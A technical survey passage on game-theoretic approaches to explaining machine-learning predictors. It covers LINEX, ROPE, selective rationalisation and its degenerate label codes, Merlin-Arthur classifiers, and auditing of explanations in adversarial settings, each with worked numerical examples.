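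Such an equilibrium may not exist. *Linear Regression Games* (Ahuja, Shanmugam and Dhurandhar, 2020) studies two players whose linear functions are added together. If the best weight for a feature is 0.8 in the first player's environment and 0.3 in the second's, the first player keeps raising its weight and the second keeps lowering its own, without end. Limiting every weight to between $-\gamma$ and $\gamma$ guarantees an equilibrium. The sum is then no longer the best choice for both environments, so it is not strictly invariant, but it can still do better than a model fit to the pooled data. In one test, the correct weights were 1 for a cause of the label and 0 for an effect of it. Least squares on the pooled data gave 0.34 and 0.67, while the bounded game gave 0.95 and 0.05.

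### How LINEX divides one explanation

LINEX plays the bounded game in the neighbourhood of a single input $x$:

1. Draw altered copies of $x$, as LIME does, and record the predictor's output on each.
2. Draw $k$ samples from these copies with replacement. Each sample is the environment of one player.
3. Set every player's part of the explanation to zero.
4. Let the players take turns. Each subtracts the other parts' predictions from the predictor's outputs and fits a linear function to what is left over.
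5. Stop when a full round barely changes any part, and add the parts together.

With $d$ features, player $i$ chooses weights $w_i$ from the strategy set $[-\gamma, \gamma]^d$. Its utility is

$$u_i(w_i, w_{-i}) = -\sum_{\tilde{x} \in \xi_i(x)} \big(f(\tilde{x}) - w_{-i}^\top \tilde{x} - w_i^\top \tilde{x}\big)^2$$

where $\xi_i(x)$ is its sample and $w_{-i}$ is the sum of the other players' weights. A second limit, $t$, applies to the absolute weights of the whole explanation added together, and keeps the explanation short. LINEX queries the predictor no more often than LIME does, but it takes about 2.5 times as long to run.

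### The weights at equilibrium

Let $w_1^*$ and $w_2^*$ be the weights that ordinary least squares would give on each of two samples alone. These are the players' preferred weights. Theorem 1 in *Locally Invariant Explanations* gives the explanation's weight on feature $j$:

$$w_j = \begin{cases} \text{whichever of } w^*_{1j},\, w^*_{2j} \text{ is closer to zero} & \text{if they have the same sign} \\ 0 & \text{if they have opposite signs} \end{cases}$$

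$w_j$ is the median of the two preferred weights and zero. The theorem assumes that the features are independent within each sample and that $t \ge \gamma d$, so the limit on the explanation's length has no effect. *Linear Regression Games* also requires either features that average zero or an offset in the model.

Under these assumptions, each feature is a separate game. A player's best response is to bring the total to its own preferred weight, or as close as the bound allows. With $\gamma = 1$ and preferred weights of 0.8 and 0.3, the turns go as follows:

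| Turn | Player | New part | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | first | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 2 | second | −0.5 | 0.3 |
| 3 | first | 1 (1.3 without the bound) | 0.5 |
| 4 | second | −0.7 | 0.3 |

The first player cannot go any higher and the explanation already matches the second player's preferred weight, so it stays at 0.3. If the preferred weights are 0.8 and −0.3, the players end at 1 and −1, and the feature drops out of the explanation. Averaging the two fits would have given 0.55 in the first case and 0.25 in the second.

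The theorem needs a third condition, that the bound $\gamma$ is large enough, because its two assumptions do not guarantee this. If the players prefer weights of 0.8 and 0.3 and $\gamma = 0.1$, both end up at 0.1, so the explanation is 0.2 instead of 0.3. Dhurandhar and colleagues write in their supplement that $\gamma$ must be at least the smaller preferred weight, but half of that, here 0.15, is enough because both players can push in the same direction. Their plot for one flower in the IRIS dataset is consistent with this. They had set $\gamma$ to 0.329, the largest weight in either fit, and the explanation stayed the same until $\gamma$ fell below 0.165.

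With an odd number of players, the result is the median of the preferred weights alone. If a third player prefers 0.3 when the first two prefer 0.8 and −0.3, the parts are 0.3, 1 and −1, and the feature returns to the explanation with a weight of 0.3. With an even number, the result is again the median of the preferred weights and zero. LINEX therefore treats disagreements in sign more cautiously with two or four samples than with three.

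### Where the disagreement comes from

Dhurandhar and colleagues interpret the theorem to mean that LINEX tends to eliminate features whose effect on the predictor changes sign abruptly near $x$. That tendency depends on how the samples are made. In their experiments, both samples come from the same set of altered copies, so they cover the same region and differ only by chance.

Suppose the predictor is $f(t) = -|t|$, which peaks at zero, and the copies are spread evenly from −0.8 to 1.2. The least-squares line has a slope of about −0.30. With many copies, the lines fitted to the two samples both have nearly this slope, and LINEX keeps the feature even though the predictor rises over 40% of the neighbourhood. With few copies, the two fitted slopes can have opposite signs by chance when a feature's effect is small but steady. Drawing with replacement therefore makes LINEX mainly a filter for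 sampling noise. This is still useful because sampling noise is one reason LIME's explanations vary.

Samples that cover different regions would come closer to the stated aim. One example in the supplement uses a narrow and a wide sample around a point where the predictor peaks along one feature. The preferred weights for that feature are −0.033 in the narrow sample and 0.084 in the wide one. A fit to both samples together gives 0.029, and LINEX gives zero. For the second feature, whose effect is steady, the preferred weights are 0.098 and 0.102, and LINEX gives 0.093.

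### Results

Dhurandhar and colleagues tested LINEX with two samples on five datasets of tabular, image and text data. They compared it with plain LIME, an average of LIME's explanations over the two samples, MAPLE, and MeLIME, a variant of LIME that generates realistic neighbours. LINEX was significantly better in 21 of 40 comparisons and significantly worse in 5. The table shows results for IRIS, a dataset of flower measurements, and Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of clothing images.

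| | IRIS: LIME | IRIS: averaged LIME | IRIS: LINEX | Fashion-MNIST: MeLIME | Fashion-MNIST: LINEX |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infidelity | 0.015 | 0.015 | 0.013 | 0.001 | 0.100 |
| Infidelity at neighbours | 0.132 | 0.077 | 0.052 | 0.277 | 0.304 |
| Coefficient inconsistency | 0.319 | 0.143 | 0.044 | 0.007 | 0.002 |
| Sign agreement | 0.646 | 0.704 | 0.802 | 0.769 | 0.780 |

*Infidelity* is the average absolute difference between the explainer's and predictor's outputs at the explained point. The second row gives the same measure when the explanation comes from a neighbouring point. *Coefficient inconsistency* is the difference in weights between neighbours, and *sign agreement* is 1 if every feature keeps its sign across neighbours.

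On IRIS, LINEX's explanations are much more stable than LIME's and no less faithful. Smaller weights automatically reduce coefficient inconsistency, but they do not explain the gain in sign agreement, because that measure penalizes zero weights. But LIME used only ten altered copies of each flower, which left a lot of noise to remove. On a medical survey with 500 copies per case, inconsistency fell only from 0.005 to 0.003.

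The theorem doesn't fully explain the gain on IRIS. It predicts that LINEX with five samples returns the median of five separate fits. The supplement gives results for nearly the same method, which replaces the average of five LIME explanations with their median. The median was less faithful than the average and about equally stable. Since LINEX's own results changed little with the number of samples, part of its advantage probably comes from something the theorem assumes is absent, possibly correlation between features, which is hard to avoid in samples of ten.

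On Fashion-MNIST, LINEX's infidelity is a hundred times that of MeLIME. Dhurandhar and colleagues have good reason to suspect that MeLIME overfits. Its explanation has 784 weights, one per pixel, but is fitted to only 500 altered images, so it can match almost any outputs. At neighbouring images the gap is much smaller, with an infidelity of 0.277 for MeLIME and 0.304 for LINEX. Overfitting may not fully explain the gap, since MeLIME's infidelity was 0.100 in a similar set-up with colour photographs.

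LINEX also scores higher on the correlation between the average explanation for a class and the average image of that class (0.649 against 0.327). This is weak evidence, because a method that ignored the predictor and returned the average image would get a perfect score.

### Cautious or unfaithful?

The argument for dropping features with unstable signs is about *recourse*, advice on how to get a different decision. Dhurandhar and colleagues give the example of a lender that tells one applicant to increase their salary and another with a very similar profile to decrease theirs. Neither applicant should act on such advice, and an explanation that leaves out salary avoids giving it.

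But a weight of zero also suggests that salary makes no difference, which may be false. In the original setting of invariant risk minimisation, an unstable weight is a sign that a feature has no lasting connection with the label, so a predictor should not use it. An explainer, however, is fitted to the predictor's outputs. If the predictor's output rises with salary for one applicant and falls with it for another, both effects are real, and an auditor would want to know about them.

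The supplement contains cases of this kind. For six clothing images near the boundary between two classes, Dhurandhar and colleagues blanked out the 15% of pixels with the largest weights. Blanking MeLIME's pixels changed the predicted class each time, for example from sneaker to sandal, but blanking LINEX's never did, so LINEX had missed the pixels that would have changed the prediction. They consider such cases rare, because over the whole test blanking LINEX's pixels affected the predictions more than blanking MeLIME's. That test may favour LINEX, though, because LINEX's explanations resemble the garment and blanking a pixel that is already background changes nothing.

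The same question arises in a trial at a financial institution, where experts judged that LINEX's explanations of a fraud detector made sense in 913 of 1,000 cases, especially the signs of the weights. For a country index on which low values mean high risk, LINEX usually gave the negative weight the experts expected, while LIME often gave a positive one. But if the detector had learned a positive relation around some invoices, LIME's positive weight was faithful there and pointed to a fault in the detector. Agreement with experts therefore does not show which explanation was right about the predictor.

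The choice depends on the purpose, as Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola argued about stability in general. When the two preferred weights have different signs, a method could serve both applicants and auditors by reporting both weights instead of zero.

### Fitting against worst-case shifts

*Robust and Stable Black Box Explanations* (Lakkaraju, Arsov and Bastani, 2020) pits the explainer against an opponent instead of other explainers. In its motivating example, two features are perfectly correlated, and the predictor uses only the second while the explainer uses only the first. The predictor and explainer agree on every input, but if the features become independent and each is positive half the time, they agree on only half of the inputs.

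Their method, ROPE, chooses the explainer $g$ that does best against the most damaging shift $\delta$ of the data:

$$\min_{g \in \mathcal{G}} \; \max_{\delta \in \Delta} \; \mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\ell\big(g(x+\delta),\, f(x+\delta)\big)\big]$$

Here $\ell$ measures disagreement, and $\Delta$ contains shifts that move each feature by at most $\delta_{\max}$ and all features together by at most $s_0$. This is a zero-sum game between the explainer and an adversary that chooses the shift. Since the inner maximum is hard to compute, ROPE uses an upper bound on it, found by allowing a different worst shift for each input. The bound can be loose. Suppose one of two points has an error of 1 only when shifted right, and the other only when shifted left. A common shift then gives an average error of 0.5, but separate shifts give 1.

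At each training step for a linear explainer, ROPE uses the gradient of the loss with respect to the input to find the worst shift, then adjusts the explainer at the shifted input. If the gradient is (3, −2, 1) and the shift is limited to $\delta_{\max} = 1$ per feature and $s_0 = 1.5$ in total, the worst shift is (1, −0.5, 0), because the most sensitive features are shifted first. The gradient depends on both the predictor and the explainer. A random forest's output changes only in jumps, so the predictor's part of the gradient is zero almost everywhere, and this step cannot account for the jumps.

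An explainer with small error under this objective also approximately preserves the effect of each feature. If the error, measured in absolute differences, is at most $\epsilon$, then changing one feature by up to $\delta_{\max}$ changes the explainer's and the predictor's outputs by amounts that differ by at most $2\epsilon$ on average. An explainer that gave zero weight to an influential feature would violate this bound. The minimax approach therefore handles disagreement differently from LINEX. If the preferred weights are 0.8 and −0.3 in two equally noisy samples whose features have the same spread, the weight with the smallest worst-case error is the midpoint, 0.25.

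Lakkaraju and colleagues fitted explainers to a neural network using data from one state, school district or county and tested them on data from another. Each number is the share of cases in which the explainer and the network predict the same class.

| | Bail: original | Bail: shifted | School: original | School: shifted | Health: original | Health: shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.79 | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.57 | 0.81 | 0.69 |
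| SHAP | 0.76 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.59 | 0.83 | 0.68 |
| ROPE, one linear explainer | 0.61 | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| ROPE, one linear explainer per cluster | 0.79 | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.82 | 0.76 |

The ROPE paper emphasises the percentage drop in agreement with the network from original to shifted data, and the single ROPE explainer has the smallest drop. But its drop is small because its agreement was already low on the original data, and on the shifted data it never agrees with the network more often than LIME does. The version with one explainer per cluster beats LIME by 7 to 12 percentage points after the shift. The table has no clustered explainers trained without the adversary, so we can't tell from it how much of this gain comes from the minimax objective.

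These explainers also cover the whole dataset or a large cluster rather than the neighbourhood of one input. To compare them with LIME and SHAP, Lakkaraju and colleagues chose a few representative inputs and applied each input's explanation to the cases nearest to it, a much wider use than LIME was designed for.

Minimax fitting protects only against shifts in the chosen set. *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful* (2026) proves that no single simplified explanation remains faithful under every distribution. If an explainer's loss is within 0.02 of the predictor's on the training data but 0.5 worse in some rarely visited region, moving 24% of the data into that region makes the explainer's overall loss at least 0.1 worse than the predictor's. The paper recommends examining a collection of explanations instead.

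An explainer's faithfulness under a distribution shift is weak evidence that the predictor is accurate under that shift. *Faithful to What?* (2025) trained a network on California house prices, excluding the districts with the highest and lowest incomes, and fitted a linear surrogate to the network. In the high-income districts, the surrogate still matched the network even though the relation between the network's predictions and actual prices had changed.

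### Recent relatives

*Robust Surrogate Modeling for Explainable Graph Neural Networks* (2025) deals with explainers that put weights on the connections of a graph. The weighted graphs are unlike the inputs the network was trained on, so the method alternates between refining a stand-in network and updating the explainer. The paper proves that the stand-in and the original network have the same explanation, but only if that explanation is unique and stable. The alternation resembles the turns in LINEX, though the stand-in and the explainer don't compete over a common explanation.

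*Playing the network backward* (2026) describes a fixed neural network as a game. At each unit, a player can stop and receive zero, or continue and receive the unit's weighted input. The unit's output is the larger of these two values, so an equilibrium, in which players take the better option, reproduces the network's calculation. The players trace contributions through the network rather than fit a simpler function to it.

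### What a fixed predictor rules out

The local discrepancy is the error of the best explainer in the family, so no game among explainers can reduce it. For $f(t) = -|t|$ again, now on the interval from −1 to 1, the best line is flat and leaves an average squared gap of 0.083. Training the predictor together with its explainer could turn $f$ into $-|t|/2$, which would cut the gap to 0.021. LINEX and ROPE usually leave a larger gap than the minimum, because they choose their weights for stability or for shifted data.

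Keeping the predictor fixed also preserves its accuracy, whereas the training game made the bearing forecasts less accurate at every setting that noticeably reduced the deviation.

The two approaches can be combined, but using one reduces the benefit of adding the other. If training made the predictor exactly linear around a point, the same weights would fit every sample there. LINEX, ROPE and ordinary least squares would then all return the same explanation, given a loose enough limit on its length. Games among explainers matter most where the predictor bends sharply or the samples are small, but even the most stable linear explanation describes a sharp bend poorly.

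## Explainers that choose what the predictor reads

In *selective rationalisation*, the explainer selects which parts of the input the predictor receives. The selected parts, called the *rationale*, are also the explanation. The explainer therefore has much more influence over the predictor than in LINEX and ROPE, which leave the predictor unchanged, or in training with local explainers, which only adds a penalty to the predictor's loss.

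Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016), in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, set this up for text with two neural networks. A *selector* (the papers call it a generator) reads the whole text and marks each word as selected or not. The predictor $f$ then reads only the selected words. With $z_t = 1$ for a selected word and 0 otherwise, the cost of a selection $z$ from a text $x$ with label $y$ is

$$\big\lVert f(z,x) - y \big\rVert_2^2 + \lambda_1 \sum_t z_t + \lambda_2 \sum_t |z_t - z_{t-1}|$$

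The first term is the prediction error, the second penalises long selections, and the third penalises scattered ones. Both networks minimise the expected value of this sum, so they have the same objective, as in the shared-objective game.

The average review in the main dataset has 145 words, which gives more than $10^{43}$ possible selections, far too many to sum over. Instead, the selector gives each word a probability of being selected, and training samples a few selections using these probabilities. Training then adjusts the selector to make selections with lower loss more likely, and adjusts the predictor to reduce its error on the words it was given.

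The reviews describe the appearance, smell and palate of beers. The selector picked 7% to 14% of the words, and 96% of the words it picked for appearance, 95% for smell and 80% for palate came from sentences about that aspect. For a comparison model based on attention weights, the figures were 81%, 88% and 65%. But this measure only checks which sentence a word comes from, so an uninformative word in the right sentence counts as correct.

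This arrangement partly solves the problem of fidelity, since a word the predictor never reads cannot directly affect its output. Liu, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization*, mention this guarantee as a reason for the method's popularity. But the selector reads every word, so an unselected word can still affect the prediction by changing which other words the selector picks.

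### A private code for the label

The main objection to the method builds on that gap:

1. The cost rewards accurate predictions from short, unbroken selections. It contains no term for whether the selected words are evidence for the label.
2. The selector reads the whole text, so it can work out the label by itself.
3. The predictor can learn any rule that maps selections to labels, whatever the words mean to people.
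4. The selector can therefore signal the label with any two selections that the predictor can tell apart, and the cost is as low as with real evidence.

This example uses two beer reviews, with $\lambda_1 = 0.01$ and $\lambda_2 = 0.02$. The positive review, labelled 1, reads "Dark body. The head is thick, and it lasts." The negative review, labelled 0, reads "Dark body. The head is thin, and it fades." In the table, "full stop" means the one after "body".

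| Selected from the positive review | Selected from the negative review | Prediction error | Total cost per review |
|---|---|---|---|
| "head is thick" | "head is thin" | 0 | 0.07 |
| "thick" | "thin" | 0 | 0.05 |
| comma | full stop | 0 | 0.05 |

The punctuation code has the same cost as the best single words and a lower cost than the phrases a person would find clearest. It is also an equilibrium if the predictor returns 1 for a comma, 0 for a full stop and 0.5 for anything else. The predictor makes no errors, so it cannot improve. If the selector switched to "thick", the predictor would return 0.5 and the cost would rise to 0.30.

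Yu, Chang and colleagues (2019), in *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization*, call this failure *degeneration*. In another of their examples, the selector picks the first word of every text in one class and the last word of every text in the other. This code is harder to notice than one that uses punctuation, because each explanation is an ordinary word.

They also looked for the problem in practice by training the 2016 model on reviews of appearance alone and forcing it to be very concise. It tended to select colour words, such as "dark-brown/black color" for a positive review and "yellow" for a negative one. Most of these reviews begin with the colour, so colour words are a convenient signal. They may also carry some real information about the rating, so this isn't proof of an arbitrary code. But the pattern did not generalise well, as accuracy on held-out reviews was 76.4%, compared with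 82.3% for a predictor that read the full text.

A second experiment tests premise 2 more directly. Yu and colleagues also gave the selector the label that a separate classifier had predicted from the full text. With 10% of the words selected, accuracy rose from 82.1% to 87.1%, but the share of selected words that matched human annotations fell from 86.1% to 68.4%. As the objection implies, giving the selector better information about the label improved the predictions but made the explanations worse.

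### A third player that reads the rest

If the selection is a code, the real evidence must still be in the unselected text. Yu and colleagues therefore add a *complement predictor*, which tries to predict the label from the words the selector left out. The selector's objective gets a further penalty,

$$\lambda_g \max\{L_p - L_c + h,\; 0\}$$

where $L_p$ and $L_c$ are the losses of the predictor and the complement predictor and $h$ is a margin. The selector avoids the penalty only if the unselected words predict the label worse than the selected ones by at least $h$. In the example above, the punctuation code leaves "thick" and "thin" behind, so the complement predictor is always right. Selecting "thick" alone isn't enough either, because "lasts" remains. The third player pushes the selector to pick out all the evidence, where the original game needed only enough of it.

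They prove that a selection minimises the selector's whole objective if it meets three conditions: the selected words predict as well as the full text, the remaining words predict worse by the margin, and the selection is short and unbroken. The proof matches each condition to a term of the objective. It assumes such a selection exists and does not show that training will find it.

On the appearance reviews, the accuracies were:

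| | From the selected words | From the remaining words |
|---|---|---|
| Original game | 81.4% | 74.6% |
| Original game with third player | 82.9% | 73.2% |
| Selector given a predicted label | 87.0% | 85.8% |
| The same, with third player | 85.3% | 73.6% |

In the third row, the selected words seem to act as a code, since the unselected words predict almost as well. Adding the third player helps a lot there but still leaves plenty of evidence in the unselected words, since guessing without any text would be right about 51% of the time. Two human evaluators who saw only the unselected words guessed the sentiment correctly 58.0% of the time for the last version and 63.5% for the original game. The third player helped much less in a separate test on finding similar questions in a technical forum. The retrieval score was 48.6 from the selected words and 48.4 from the unselected ones, which Yu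 and colleagues attribute partly to the many informative words in each question.

Even when the three conditions hold exactly, a code can survive. Wäldchen, Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability Guarantees with Merlin-Arthur Classifiers*, give a counterexample based on negation, which we can write out with four film reviews:

| Review | Label | Selected | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|
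| The film was good | positive | good | The film was |
| The film was not bad | positive | The, bad | film was not |
| The film was bad | negative | bad | The film was |
| The film was not good | negative | The, good | film was not |

The four selections are all different, so the predictor is always right. Each remainder occurs once in each class, so the complement predictor can do no better than chance. Yet the selector uses "The" as a code for "not", and a reader who sees "The" and "good" given as the reason for a negative prediction learns nothing useful. Wäldchen and colleagues claim only that any theoretical guarantee has to deal with this case, not that it is likely in real applications.

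### Competing selectors for each class

*A Game Theoretic Approach to Class-wise Selective Rationalization* (Chang, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) uses competition between selectors instead. To find evidence for a negative label, one selector picks text from negative reviews and a second picks text from positive ones. A discriminator receives a selection and predicts which selector produced it. Both selectors are trained to make it predict the first. Another group of players does the same for positive labels.

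The rival can copy the first selector's choices only when its own texts contain the same words. If the first selector picks a word from a fraction $p$ of the negative reviews, and the word occurs in a fraction $q$ of the positive ones, the rival's best strategy is to pick it from a fraction $\min\{p, q\}$. Suppose commas occur in 90% of the reviews of each class, while "thin" occurs in 30% of the negative reviews and 5% of the positive ones. The rival can fully match a first selector that relies on commas, but it can pick "thin" from only 5% of the positive reviews, so the first selector does better to pick real evidence such as "thin".

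The proof treats a text as a bag of words that occur independently within each class, and it assumes that the selectors also choose each word independently. Negation violates both assumptions, since the meaning of "good" depends on whether "not" comes before it. Wäldchen and colleagues criticise the independence assumption as unrealistic for most datasets, including those Chang and colleagues used.

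Chang and colleagues compared the selections with human annotations for six aspects of beer and hotel reviews, and their method came first on five. On the smell of beers, its precision was 50.3%, against 70.5% for their version of the 2016 model. They suggest that the annotated passages about smell often mix praise and criticism, and that a selector meant to pick out only one side will skip them.

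One advantage of the method is that it can show evidence on both sides. For a positive review of a beer's appearance, it selected a passage about the lasting foam as evidence for the rating and "really light body like water" as evidence against. The second phrase describes how the beer feels in the mouth, so the selector found a negative comment, but on the wrong topic.

### Merlin, Morgana and Arthur

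The games so far do not include a measure of how informative the selections are. Wäldchen and colleagues provide one, based on the Merlin-Arthur protocol from interactive proof theory. Arthur is the predictor. Merlin is a selector trained to get the correct class from Arthur, and Morgana is a selector trained to get the wrong one. Arthur sees the selection but not which selector sent it, and may answer "don't know".

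In the beer example, every review contains a comma and a full stop. If Arthur accepts the punctuation code, Morgana can take the full stop from any positive review and get the answer "negative". Training then leads Arthur to answer "don't know" to punctuation, so Merlin has to send something that Morgana cannot find in reviews of the other class.

Two error rates describe the outcome. Let $\epsilon_c$ be the share of inputs for which Arthur fails to give the correct class on Merlin's selection, and $\epsilon_s$ the share for which he gives the wrong class on Morgana's, each taken for the worse of the two classes. The *precision* of Merlin's selections is the average probability that another input containing the same selected feature belongs to the same class. Wäldchen and colleagues prove that

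$$\text{precision} \;\ge\; 1 - \epsilon_c - \frac{r}{1 - \epsilon_c + r/B}, \qquad r = \frac{\kappa\,\epsilon_s}{\alpha}$$

$B$ is the ratio of the larger class to the smaller. When a convincing feature is available, $\alpha$ compares how often Morgana finds one with how often Merlin does. If Morgana is a weak searcher, a low $\epsilon_s$ means little, and dividing by $\alpha$ corrects for that. Unlike Chang and colleagues' result, the bound does not assume independent features or perfect players.

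The constant $\kappa$, the *asymmetric feature correlation*, is the weak point. In the paper's illustration, where $\kappa$ is 6, six images in one class each show a different fish, and a seventh shows six different fruits. In the other class, six images each show one of those fruits, and a seventh shows all six fish. Merlin can send a fish for the first class and a fruit for the second. This works for twelve of the fourteen images, and Morgana can exploit it only in the other two. But each fish occurs once in each class, so its precision is only 0.5.

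With both error rates at 5%, equal classes and $\alpha = 1$, the bound guarantees a precision of 0.90 if $\kappa = 1$, 0.71 if $\kappa = 6$ and 0.44 if $\kappa = 20$. The last guarantee is worthless because an uninformative feature already has a precision of 0.5. Wäldchen and colleagues cannot compute $\kappa$ for realistic datasets. They show that it is at most the number of features an input can contain, which may be enormous, and conjecture that Merlin would find it hard to exploit a large value. They could measure precision directly on pairs of handwritten digits, and it was always above the bound calculated with $\kappa$ treated as small. For small selections, it was far above the bound.

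In another of their experiments, they deliberately encouraged a code, and one emerged in training. They used census data with the person's sex as the label, let Merlin send a single feature, and penalised Merlin for sending "sex". Without Morgana, Merlin sent education for men and working hours for women, and Arthur decoded this. When they required Arthur to resist Morgana at least 90% of the time, Merlin sent "sex" despite the same penalty. A much larger penalty prevented this, but accuracy fell to 45%.

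A feature can have high precision without causing the label. Wäldchen and colleagues had removed marital status and family relationship from the data because both are strongly correlated with sex. When they left these features in, Merlin used them to communicate sex, and Morgana could not prevent this because the correlation exists in the data.

### Equilibria that grow from early mistakes

A code at least predicts well, but the players can also settle on a selection that predicts poorly. Suppose reviews containing "dark" are positive 60% of the time, while "thick" would identify positive reviews perfectly. If the selector picks "dark" early in training, the predictor learns to return 0.6 for it, with an expected squared error of 0.24. The predictor has never read "thick", so it returns 0.5 for that word, with an error of 0.25. The selector therefore does slightly better with "dark" and keeps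 picking it, and the predictor never learns that "thick" indicates a positive review. Neither player gains by changing alone, although both would gain by changing together.

The literature calls this *interlocking*, as in the 2021 paper by Yu and others, *Understanding Interlocking Dynamics of Cooperative Rationalization*. Liu and colleagues list that paper among several that add a module with access to the full text. In the example, such a module could learn that "thick" matters even while the selector leaves it out. They also list giving the two networks different learning rates and making them share part of their structure. The survey *Interpreting Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (2021) describes a more drastic remedy, training the selector and the predictor separately. Random sampling also gives some protection, because the predictor occasionally reads words the selector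 is not yet likely to pick. In the 2016 experiments, the selections were poor for the first few passes through the data and then improved sharply.

Liu and colleagues argue that early accidents can also produce a code in a dataset without misleading correlations. Suppose every review contains a full stop, and an untrained selector picks it from 55% of positive reviews and 45% of negative ones. In the whole dataset, the presence of a full stop doesn't help predict the label. But if the classes are equally common, 55% of the selected full stops come from positive reviews. The predictor learns to lean slightly towards "positive" when it reads one. This rewards the selector for picking more full stops from positive reviews, which strengthens the correlation.

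To support this, they trained a selector to pick about 10% of each text, with no reward for accuracy. A predictor trained on these essentially random fragments of beer reviews reached about 95% accuracy on the training data. A predictor trained on full texts was right on only about 58% of the same fragments. They conclude that the fragments contain very little sentiment and that the first predictor had learned from trivial patterns.

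The experiment is weaker than it looks. Without a reward for accuracy, a selector is unlikely to treat the classes differently, and the first predictor did much worse on new reviews, so the 95% probably comes mostly from memorisation. The 58% may also be too low, since a predictor trained on full texts has not learned to classify fragments. In 2019 experiments by Yu and colleagues, a predictor trained on a random 10% of the words reached 65.7%, though it was predicting appearance rather than smell. The result still shows how readily a predictor learns meaningless patterns, which is the first step of the feedback loop. Liu and colleagues illustrate the complete loop with a positive review from which the 2016 method selected only a full stop, an example they call cherry-picked.

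Liu and colleagues' remedy resembles Morgana. An attacker selects parts of the text that make the predictor give a wrong label, and training pushes the predictor to give all labels equal probability on those parts. If the full stop has become a sign of a positive review, the attacker picks it from negative reviews, and the predictor learns to ignore it. They report that their method significantly outperforms recent methods on six text and two graph datasets.

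### Why a local surrogate cannot carry a code

An explainer can pass a code to the predictor only if the predictor receives the explainer's output. In the training game of Lee and colleagues, as in LIME and ExpO, the predictor always reads the complete input and receives nothing from the local explainer, so removing the explainer after training would not change any predictions. A selector cannot be removed in this way, because it supplies the predictor's input.

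Local surrogates have a different loophole, because the training penalty covers only the points in the neighbourhoods. Suppose these points are all whole numbers and the predictor is $f(t) = t + \sin(2\pi t)$. At every whole number $f(t) = t$, so a straight line fits perfectly and the local discrepancy is zero in every neighbourhood. The explanation gives a slope of 1, but the predictor's slope is about 7.3 at those points and about −5.3 halfway between consecutive whole numbers.

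## When the predictor's owner and the explainer want different things

In the training game of Lee and colleagues, whoever writes the predictor's objective also wants good explanations, so the objective penalizes the predictor for being hard to explain. A bank that has refused a loan may not want good explanations. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes cooperative contexts, such as debugging and scientific research, from adversarial ones, in which the provider and the recipient of an explanation have opposed interests. An applicant might use the explanation to contest the refusal as discriminatory, so the bank gains most from an explanation that nobody can contest. The predictor's owner may therefore be the adversary, whereas the owner of a Merlin-Arthur classifier trains an adversary to get better explanations.

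### Who moves first and who sees what

Four arrangements recur in this literature. They differ in the order of moves and in what the outsider can observe:

| Arrangement | Order of moves | What the outsider observes | What the outsider wants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passive audit | Owner fixes predictor and explanations, auditor checks them | Decisions and explanations for a random sample of people | To know how often explanations are wrong |
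| Examination by query | Owner fixes predictor, examiner chooses inputs | The output on any input | To find faulty or unlawful behaviour |
| Regulation | Regulator sets a rule, owner chooses predictor | A simple summary of the predictor | Accuracy together with a public aim, such as fairness |
| Advice | Owner chooses predictor and explanation, applicant acts | One decision and one explanation | A better decision at low cost |

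In all four, the owner wants accurate or profitable predictions, and often also wants to avoid challenges and keep the predictor secret.

*Explanation Design in Strategic Learning* (2025) studies the last arrangement, in which applicants change their own features in response to an explanation. Even an honest explanation can harm them. Suppose a score rises by one point per unit of some feature up to the applicant's current value and is flat beyond it. A line fitted evenly around that value has slope 0.5. If each unit of change takes effort equivalent to 0.3 points, an applicant who raises the feature expects a net gain of 0.2 points per unit but loses 0.3.

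### The owner's room for choice

An owner can influence an explanation without lying. Bordt and colleagues argue that a complicated predictor has no single true reason for a decision, so the owner can choose among several defensible explanations by picking the explanation method, its settings, the predictor itself and, for some methods, the reference data. On a German credit dataset, Bordt and colleagues found more than 100 different counterfactual explanations for each person, such as "you would have received the loan if your income had been higher". On a diabetes dataset, a linear model and a random forest agreed on 94% of predictions, but SHAP could explain the same prediction quite differently for the two. These examples show that owners have this choice, but not how often they could use it to conceal discrimination.

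Owners can also deliberately build predictors that mislead local explainers. In *The Bouncer Problem*, Le Merrer and Trédan (2019) prove that a remote user cannot verify an explanation in isolation, and find that comparing several is unlikely to expose a false one in practice.

A low local discrepancy would reduce the owner's freedom. A line fitted to $f(t) = t^3$ around zero has a slope of 0.6 if the neighbourhood runs from −1 to 1, and 2.4 if it runs from −2 to 2, so the owner can quadruple a feature's apparent weight by widening the neighbourhood. If $f$ were exactly linear over the wider interval, both choices would give the same slope. Bordt and colleagues similarly expect that much of their criticism does not apply to inherently interpretable models, but they know of no research that tests such models in an adversarial setting.

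### What an auditor can learn from a sample

*Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) studies how much data a passive auditor needs. In its model, an explanation of a yes-or-no decision at $x$ consists of a region $R_x$ around $x$ and a simple classifier $g_x$ that should match the predictor there. The auditor receives the data, decisions and explanations for $n$ randomly drawn people, and cannot ask about anyone else. For example, the auditor could be a group of applicants who pool the letters they received from a bank.

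The *local loss* at $x$ is the share of people in the region for whom the explanation gives the wrong decision. The *explainability loss* is the share of people whose local loss reaches a threshold $\gamma$:

$$L(x) = \Pr\big[g_x(x') \ne f(x') \mid x' \in R_x\big], \qquad L_\gamma = \Pr\big[L(x) \ge \gamma\big]$$

The local loss plays the same role as the local discrepancy. Counting how often it exceeds a threshold distinguishes having a few terrible explanations from having many mediocre ones, which an average would not do.

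The number of samples depends mainly on the *locality* $p$, the smallest share of the population that any region contains. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove that for any auditor, and almost any population, there are a predictor and an explainer that make the auditor's estimate wrong with probability at least one third whenever

$$n \le \frac{c_0}{\varepsilon\, p^{\,1 - c_1\varepsilon}}$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the larger of the error tolerances for the threshold and the estimated share, and $c_0$ and $c_1$ are constants. When $\varepsilon$ is small, the required sample size grows almost in proportion to $1/p$. The result holds even if every explanation is as simple as "everyone in this box gets the same decision".

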